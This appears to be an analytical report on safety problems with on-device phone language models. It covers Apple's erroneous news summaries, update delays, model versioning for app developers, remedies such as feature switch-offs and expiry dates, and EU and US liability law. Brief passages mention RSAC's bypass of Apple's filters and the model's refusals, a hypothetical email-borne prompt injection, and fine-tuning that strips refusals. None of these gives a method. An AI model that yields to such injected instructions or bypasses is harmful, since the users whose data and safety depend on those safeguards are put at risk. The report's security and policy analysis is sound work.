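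News summaries returned in a test version of iOS 26 in the summer of 2025, although the BBC had asked Apple not to bring the feature back. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reports that users could now choose which categories of apps to summarize, and that Apple labeled the summaries somewhat better. The summaries still contained errors, and one combined five news items into a line about the smell of cannabis, Ozzy Osbourne's influence on heavy metal, and "smell and age intelligence".

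heise online attributes the errors to the task. The model has to shorten a notification that is already short, and it can't open the article to check what the headline means. If that is right, a new filter would not help much, and a larger model might still guess. Apple published no error rate for the old summaries or the new ones, so outsiders can't tell whether the second version made fewer mistakes or just carried better warnings.

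The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders had demanded that Apple keep the feature off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. No current language model could meet that condition. A better condition would have been for Apple to publish the feature's error rate on a fixed set of real headlines, measured before it switched the feature off and again before it turned it back on.

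### The filter bypass reported in October 2025

RSAC, which runs a large annual security conference, found a way past both Apple's filters and the model's own refusals. According to RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, the method worked on 76 of 100 random prompts, so the true success rate is plausibly between about 67% and 84%.

| Date | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---:|
| October 15, 2025 | RSAC reports the bypass to Apple | 0 |
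| February 2026 | Apple announces a new model and changed guardrails for iOS 26.4 | at least 109 |
| March 24, 2026 | Apple releases iOS 26.4 with protection against the bypass | 160 |
| First half of May 2026 | More than 55% of iPhones and iPads have iOS 26.4 | 198 to 212 |

Apple could have delivered a fix earlier, since it released iOS 26.2 and 26.3 in the meantime. TidBITS reports in *Apple Relaunches Background Security Improvements with WebKit Patch* (2026) that Apple also first used its quick patches publicly on March 17, a week before iOS 26.4 came out, to fix a flaw in WebKit. Apple has not explained the delay, but the fix may have depended on the new model in iOS 26.4, which Apple had to finish and test first.

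Apple describes the iOS 26.4 model as better at following instructions and using tools, and the new guardrails as less likely to block harmless content. It does not mention the bypass there. A single update thus replaced the model, loosened the filters for ordinary requests and closed a security hole. RSAC gives no success rate for its attack on iOS 26.4, so it is unknown how well the fix works. Repeating the 100 prompts would give a first estimate, and testing a few hundred harmless prompts would show whether the filters now block fewer harmless requests.

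RSAC estimates that between 100,000 and more than a million people were using apps through which an attacker could have exploited the flaw. This is a rough estimate, based on the number of App Store reviews and an assumption that 0.5% to 5% of customers write one. People whose apps held sensitive data, such as health records or family videos, were most at risk. Devices that had never been updated to iOS 26 were not exposed through apps using Apple's developer framework, which did not exist on earlier systems.

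RSAC saw no sign that attackers had used the bypass, which is only mildly reassuring when there are no logs to search.

The delays in these two cases, 44 days to switch off a feature and 160 to repair a filter, may not be typical. Public embarrassment over the BBC's headlines probably made Apple act faster, whereas RSAC reported its finding privately. Turning off a feature is also much simpler than finding out why three layers of protection failed. But downloading the update wasn't the slowest step in either case. Apple could shorten both delays without changing the phones, by deciding faster and by preparing a way to send filter fixes separately.

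### Phones that stay on older models

A phone can have every available update and still run an old model. *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Google listed only seven phones that support Gemini Nano 4. Four were from Google's Pixel 11 series and three were Samsung's latest folding phones. New features built on the model require at least 12 GB of memory and an approved chip, which a software update can't add. Google may have added phones to the list since, but most Android phones that run Gemini Nano will keep an earlier version.

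Apple's on-device model now varies by device too. Before iOS 27, every supported device ran the same one. Now the most powerful devices run Core Advanced and the rest run the smaller Core, as an Apple employee explains in Apple Developer Forums' *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*. In June 2026, the only iPhones listed for Core Advanced were the iPhone Air and the two iPhone 17 Pro models. Either model may have a fault that the other lacks, so Apple has to test both and may have to repair each separately.

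Phone makers' update promises don't establish how long an old language model will receive repairs. Google promises seven years of Android and security updates for Pixel phones from the Pixel 8 onward, and Samsung makes a similar promise for its flagship phones from the Galaxy S24 onward. These promises cover the operating system, so a phone could receive security patches until its seventh year while its language model stayed unchanged after the second. With Apple, even how long the operating system will be supported is uncertain. In the Apple Developer Forums thread *Supported iOS versions 12, 15, 16, 18, 26?*, a developer complains that the company doesn't publish which versions of iOS still receive security fixes.

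An older model can be as safe as a newer one. It usually makes more mistakes, but it also does less, and people have had more time to find its faults. The danger is that someone finds a serious fault after the maker has moved its staff to the next model. Google would then have to build and test a separate fix for each generation still in use.

Continuing to update their filters may be the cheapest way to protect these phones. A filter with a few hundred million weights fits on hardware that cannot hold the newest model. Makers could also publish the date when safety repairs for each model will end, as they already do for operating systems. Buyers of used phones would benefit most, since they often get a phone near the end of its support and cannot look up the state of its model.

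### What a new model breaks

Replacing a model can cause new faults. The developer whose health app lost its glucose summaries in the iOS 27 beta could not keep the older model. In Apple Developer Forums' *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, an Apple engineer confirms that apps cannot pin a model version (keep using it after an update) or check which version is running.

Apple advises developers to compare the old and new models, but they have to save the old model's answers in advance because Apple includes the older model only in its beta program. An app can check the operating system version and use one prompt for iOS 26.0 to 26.3 and another from 26.4 on. From iOS 27, however, the version alone doesn't show whether a device has Core or Core Advanced. A careful developer in December 2026 may therefore have four models to test.

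Developers who had trained adapters lost more. In *Foundation Models adapter training*, Apple told them to train a new adapter of about 160 MB for every version of the model, and to check its quality and safety again. Apple estimated that training an adapter for a complex task took more than 5,000 examples. In June 2026, a developer asked when the tools for iOS 27 would appear. An Apple employee answered in Apple Developer Forums' *Adapter Training Toolkit* that Apple no longer supports adapters from iOS 27 on.

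Apple had recommended adapters to developers who needed the model to follow a particular policy. An app that relied on an adapter to keep children's stories gentle, for example, lost that behavior when the user installed iOS 27. The developer would have had to rebuild it with written instructions.

If every app could pin the model version it was tested with, a fault would survive in hundreds of apps after Apple had repaired it, which is a good reason not to allow pinning. But banning it forces developers to release on a model they may not have finished testing. A short overlap between versions would be a reasonable compromise. AICore already stores two models for three days, so a phone with enough free space could keep both for a few weeks and let an app fall back on the old one. Apple or Google could end the overlap early if the update fixed a dangerous fault.

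### Comparing the remedies

The table compares five ways to deal with a fault on phones already sold. The day counts come from the two Apple cases, and the other speeds are estimates based on how the update routes work.

| Remedy | Speed | Reach | Phones that stay offline | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter update | Days if sent separately, 160 days with iOS 26.4 | Every app that uses the filter | No effect | A maker could quietly block lawful topics |
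| Feature switch-off | Hours through a server, 44 days with iOS 18.3 | One feature or category | No effect | A maker could remove features people paid for |
| Model replacement | Days through AICore or Chrome, months with iOS | Every feature that uses the model | No effect | Low, but it can break apps |
| Remote disabling | Hours once the phone is online | Everything that depends on the model | No effect | High |
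| Expiry date | Fixed in advance | Every copy whose software enforces the date | Works | High, especially for owners of old phones |

For a fault like the false headlines, switching off only the affected feature is usually the best first step. It stops the harm before anyone understands the cause and leaves the rest of the phone working. It would work better if phones checked a short, signed list of disabled features every day, as Chrome already checks for adapters. A filter update is better when the harmful requests are easy to recognize, but it does nothing in apps whose developers have turned the filters off.

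Disabling the whole model can also do harm. Chrome uses Gemini Nano to detect scams, so removing the model removes that protection. A maker would have to weigh the fault against the scams that people would then fall for, and it could easily misjudge this if it knew only about the fault. Remote disabling makes more sense when the model is compromised, for instance when an attacker has tampered with its weights.

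Some organizations can already switch off AI features on devices they manage. An Apple product manager writes in *Apple Intelligence Management*, on the Apple Developer Forums, that these organizations can turn off individual features, but that Apple has no setting to allow only those that run on the device. An employer worried about confidential data might therefore turn off a harmless local feature along with the cloud service behind it.

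An expiry date is the only remedy in the table that works on a phone with no connection. The model would run for a set period after the phone last checked in with the maker, then stop. With a 30-day limit, a phone that lost its connection just before a fault was discovered would stop using the model within a month.

The same rule would take the assistant away from a sailor or an aid worker who had been offline for 31 days, perhaps just when they needed first-aid advice or a translation. A longer limit would spare more of these people but would also leave faulty models running longer. Neither Apple nor Google documents an expiry date meant for safety. Chrome's 30-day rule comes closest, but Google presents it as part of managing storage.

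Expiry dates and remote disabling give someone else power over a device that its owner has paid for. A maker could let old models expire to sell new phones. A government could press a company to turn off translation during protests, and an attacker who took over the update system could disable millions of assistants at once. These risks are a reason to limit the use of an off switch but not to do without one, because Apple and Google can already change almost anything on a phone through ordinary updates. A maker could publicly report each switch-off and the reason for it, disable only the faulty feature, and have the switch-off end automatically unless the company renews it. It should also notify the user, which Google doesn't do when it replaces the model in Chrome.

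None of these remedies works on downloaded open weights, because the owner can run the file in a program that never contacts the maker or enforces an expiry date.

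## What the law requires after a device is sold

A maker that can repair or disable a faulty model does not always have a legal duty to do so. In a hypothetical case, a doctor writes to a patient, "Stop the blood thinner two days before surgery, not sooner." The phone's built-in model shortens this to "Stop the blood thinner." The patient stops a week early and has a stroke, and other owners report similar mistakes. The table lists what the main laws would require of the phone's maker.

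| Law | Applies from | Effect in this case |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 | Documents about the model, but no safety standard |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | Probably none, because the feature isn't sold as a medical tool |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | September 11, 2026 for reporting, December 11, 2027 for most other duties | None, unless an attacker caused the mistake |
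| EU General Product Safety Regulation | December 13, 2024 | A warning and a fix, if the phone counts as dangerous |
| New EU Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 | Compensation, if the summary counts as a defect |
| UK rules on connected devices | April 29, 2024 | None |
| California, New York and Illinois AI laws | January 2026 (California), January 2027 (the others) | None |

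### The AI Act's duties for a small model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems, which are the products built on them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. For most language models, the number of operations is roughly

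$$C \approx 6PD,$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. One of the Commission's examples has only 600 million weights but passes the threshold because its maker trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another has 3.8 billion weights and falls short, with 3.3 trillion tokens. A 3-billion-weight model passes at about 5.6 trillion. The Decoder reports that AI Forensics considers Apple's model to be over the threshold.

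The provider of a general-purpose model must document the model's training, testing and evaluation results, give app developers the information they need to build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The evaluation results go to regulators on request, not to the public. None of these duties limits how often the model may write something dangerous, so the maker in the blood-thinner case could comply fully while the model kept writing wrong summaries.

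Regulators could still use these rules to obtain the figures that makers withhold. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, seek its recall, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For example, it could ask Apple for refusal rates before and after compression. App developers can also complain to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, if a model's provider breaks the rules.

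Providers of models placed on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. AI Forensics believes this delay covers Apple, but that is doubtful for the model it tested, which reached the public with iOS 26 in September 2025. Apple would have to argue that the earlier beta counted as placing the model on the market, or that the model came from the same initial training run as an older one, since the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one such run as a single model. That would be even harder to argue for the 2026 models, especially Core Advanced, whose design is so different that Apple presumably trained it from scratch.

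Under the guidelines, a company that has a model developed and releases it under its own name is the provider, so helping to develop those models doesn't make Google responsible for them.

### High-risk systems and the postponed dates

The EU AI Act's strictest product rules apply to high-risk systems, whose providers must manage risks, test for accuracy and report serious incidents. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these rules to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

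An ordinary summary feature would probably fall outside both groups. Under the Act, a system's purpose is what the provider states in its instructions and advertising, and a phone maker doesn't normally sell message summaries as a way to manage medication. A health app sold for that purpose might well count as a medical device. The European Union also narrowed the term "safety component" by explaining that a system intended only for user assistance or convenience has no safety function. The definition still includes components whose failure endangers people's health, which describes the blood-thinner summary quite well. But to classify a phone feature as high-risk, a regulator would also have to show that the phone needs an outside safety assessment.

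If the maker sold the first unit of a type of phone before the rules start, later units are exempt too unless the design changes significantly. The regulation doesn't settle whether replacing the phone's language model is such a change.

One recent rule covers the output of models of any size. Since December 2, 2026, a provider may not sell an AI system that foreseeably and repeatedly generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of a person without that person's consent, unless the system has reasonable safeguards. The regulation's introduction lists refusal training, prompt guardrails and output controls as examples. According to the introduction, safeguards should withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". On a phone, this presumably includes rewording a prompt but not extracting the weights. The standard is sensible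 for a filter that an expert can remove, but the Act has no matching rule for dangerous medical text.

### What the Act means by a recall

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available, and recall as getting back, taking out of service or disabling a system made available to deployers. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers. Read literally, disabling the summaries would therefore count as a recall on a nurse's work phone but not on the patient's own phone. Both definitions also cover only AI systems, although the Commission's powers include recalling a model. The Commission could probably get the same result by asking for other measures, but a maker would have grounds to dispute the order.

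National authorities may be responsible for Apple's summaries while the AI Office is responsible for the model that writes them. The AI Office supervises models and also many systems whose provider built the underlying model. But the Digital Omnibus makes an exception for systems related to products covered by certain EU safety laws, including the law on radio equipment, which covers phones.

### Could Apple's model count as a systemic risk?

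Providers of models with "systemic risk" have to evaluate and reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A serious incident includes a malfunction that indirectly causes death or serious harm to someone's health, so the stroke would qualify. Providers of other general-purpose models don't have to report serious incidents. AI Forensics argues that Apple's model could count as a systemic-risk model because of its reach.

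The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* sets out two ways a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk. It may have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, or the Commission may designate it as having equivalent "capabilities or an impact".

Apple's on-device models are almost certainly below the compute threshold. A 3-billion-weight model would need about 556 trillion training tokens to reach it, 15 times as many as the largest training set in the Commission's examples. Core Advanced would need 83 trillion, even if all 20 billion of its weights counted for every token. When a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, known as distillation, the count excludes the larger model's training but includes the compute used to generate private training text. If a model with 500 billion active weights wrote 2 trillion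 tokens of such text, that would add about $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

The case for designation therefore depends on impact. The criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act include the number of registered end users and the model's reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model. Apple very likely passes that number if companies that develop iPhone apps count. A recital of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also includes the number of users a model may affect.

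The main objection is that, under the Act's definition, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of a model, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as AI improves, and a phone model falls far short of it. The stereotyped summaries that AI Forensics found also don't depend on advanced capabilities. Consistent with this, the Commission's guidelines let a provider contest its classification by showing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities.

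The text of the law gives AI Forensics some support, because the words "or an impact" would mean little if only capability counted. But the Commission has to weigh all the criteria together, and designating a model for its reach alone would be open to a strong court challenge, so a designation is possible but unlikely. AI Forensics has still identified a weakness in the law, which ties incident reporting mainly to capability even though a minor fault on hundreds of millions of phones can injure many people.

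Google might face the same question for a different reason. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, a smaller variant of a general-purpose model is still general-purpose. By the same logic, a phone model cut down from a systemic-risk model might inherit that model's stricter duties. It is unclear whether a distilled model would too, because the Commission's guidelines mention distillation as one way of developing a single model but exclude the larger model's training from the compute count.

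### When a harmful answer is a vulnerability

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices, including phones sold before it took effect. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. TechTarget explains that an actively exploited vulnerability is a flaw that attackers have used in the real world.

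Under the Act, a vulnerability counts as exploited only if a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. The false blood-thinner summary is dangerous, but it is a routine bug because nobody attacked the phone. If a stranger had hidden instructions in an email to make the model change the dose, the same summary would be evidence of an exploited vulnerability. An owner who gets the model on their own phone to answer a request it would normally refuse does not meet the Act's test, because the owner is not acting without permission.

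RSAC's bypass of Apple's filters was probably a vulnerability, since an attacker could have used it through apps that handle private data. But RSAC saw no sign that anyone had done so, so the 24-hour rule would not apply to a similar discovery today. From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to fix vulnerabilities without delay, whether or not anyone has exploited them, and Apple would find it hard to justify another 160-day wait.

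The time limit for reporting an attack starts only when the manufacturer learns of it. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* points out that a customer complaint or a news story is enough to start it. For an on-device model, the manufacturer may have no other way to learn of an attack.

The Act will also require manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years. This should help owners of phones with older models, because the manufacturer would have to fix a flaw that lets an attacker control the model, even after moving on to a newer one. It would not have to improve an old model that only makes more mistakes. After support ends, the manufacturer must still report exploited flaws but no longer has to fix them. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) notes that the Commission's July guidance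 on the Act is not binding.

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act requires less. Makers of phones and other connected devices must avoid universal default passwords, provide a contact for reporting security problems and publish how long they will provide security updates, but the law sets no minimum period. Buyers can therefore find out when security updates will end, but not whether anyone will correct the model's false summaries before then.

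### Product safety and compensation

The General Product Safety Regulation is the EU law most likely to require action over the blood-thinner summaries. It requires manufacturers to sell only safe consumer products, and to warn customers and correct the problem if a product turns out to be dangerous. Manufacturers must also report deaths and serious harm to health linked to a product's use, which the AI Act doesn't require for an ordinary phone model. In a recall, consumers can usually choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. A software update that removes the fault would presumably count as a repair.

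It is unclear whether giving wrong information makes a phone dangerous under the regulation. Most recalls concern physical hazards such as fires and choking. But the regulation also requires authorities to consider a product's evolving, learning and predictive functions, so it was evidently meant to cover more than physical hazards.

The Product Liability Directive covers compensation after an injury. It explicitly treats software as a product, and the injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from an update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A phone's maker could therefore be liable for a model that worked when the customer bought the phone but began to garble prescriptions after an update.

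Two identical phones will fall under different rules if the maker supplies one on December 5, 2026 and the other on December 15. Courts may have to decide whether a model delivered in a 2027 update to a 2025 phone counts as a new product.

Makers will probably argue that a summary is information, which the directive's introduction says is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice in an Austrian newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The better argument seems to be that a phone is different, because its software's function is to produce the summary, whereas a newspaper only carries a columnist's words. However, no court has yet tested that argument under the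 new directive.

In a lawsuit, a maker might also have to disclose test results, such as an error rate it measured before release. The court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

### The American laws

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A 3-billion-weight model would have to be trained on more than 5,500 trillion tokens to qualify. The law's main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall on developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. Apple and Google earn far more than that, but their small models are still not frontier models. SB 53 also focuses on catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. New York's RAISE Act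 and Illinois's SB 315 also target large frontier developers.

Ferrara warns that evaluations under laws such as SB 53 may not cover the version of a model that ships. The gap is larger for small phone models, because SB 53 doesn't require their makers to evaluate any version.

General consumer law applies to small models, mainly by prohibiting deceptive claims. In 2024 the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. The company had advertised a severe error rate below one in 100,000, which the attorney general said was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing. The case shows that a state can challenge an accuracy figure without a special AI law, but it also gives companies a reason not to publish one.

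American manufacturers must also tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which mostly handles physical dangers, about product defects that could create a substantial hazard. Injured people can sue under state product liability law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such a claim proceed against Character Technologies, the maker of a chatbot app, to the extent that it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas the app expressed. The same distinction would apply to a blood-thinner claim.

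### Who answers for a compressed model

When a provider compresses its own model, the EU treats the compressed build as the same model. The Commission's guidelines mention quantization as part of developing a single model, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reads them as saying that the original provider's changes never create a new one. The provider has to keep its documentation up to date, but the guidelines do not require a separate evaluation of each build. This suits the law's focus on general abilities, which usually survive compression, but it works poorly for refusals, which can differ between two 4-bit builds of the same model.

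An app developer who compresses someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model only after changing the original significantly. The Commission's rough test is whether the change used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the developer can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold for an ordinary model is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$. Q-resafe's repair took 1.2 GPU hours, which is roughly $6.5 \times 10^{17}$ operations by the Commission's hardware-based method, or about 1/50,000 of that threshold. Ordinary post-training quantization uses no training compute. Training on ten harmful examples would also fall far below the threshold, even though it can destroy a model's refusals.

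The original maker's duties may not help the app developer much either. A maker that releases a model under an open license doesn't have to give documentation to developers who build on it, unless the model has systemic risk. Licenses that require extra permission above a certain number of users don't qualify for this exemption. If a maker has clearly excluded the EU from its model's distribution, a developer who sells an app containing the model there becomes the model's provider and takes on the maker's duties.

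If an app injures someone, the Product Liability Directive treats its developer as the manufacturer of the software, liable for the whole product, including any free model inside it. The model's original maker is exempt if it supplied the model as free, open-source software outside any commercial activity. If it supplied the model commercially, it could share liability as the maker of a defective component, but not for a defect that the developer introduced by compressing the model. A court would therefore need to know whether the original model made the same mistake as the compressed one, and a developer who never ran both on the same prompts would have no evidence to shift any of the blame.
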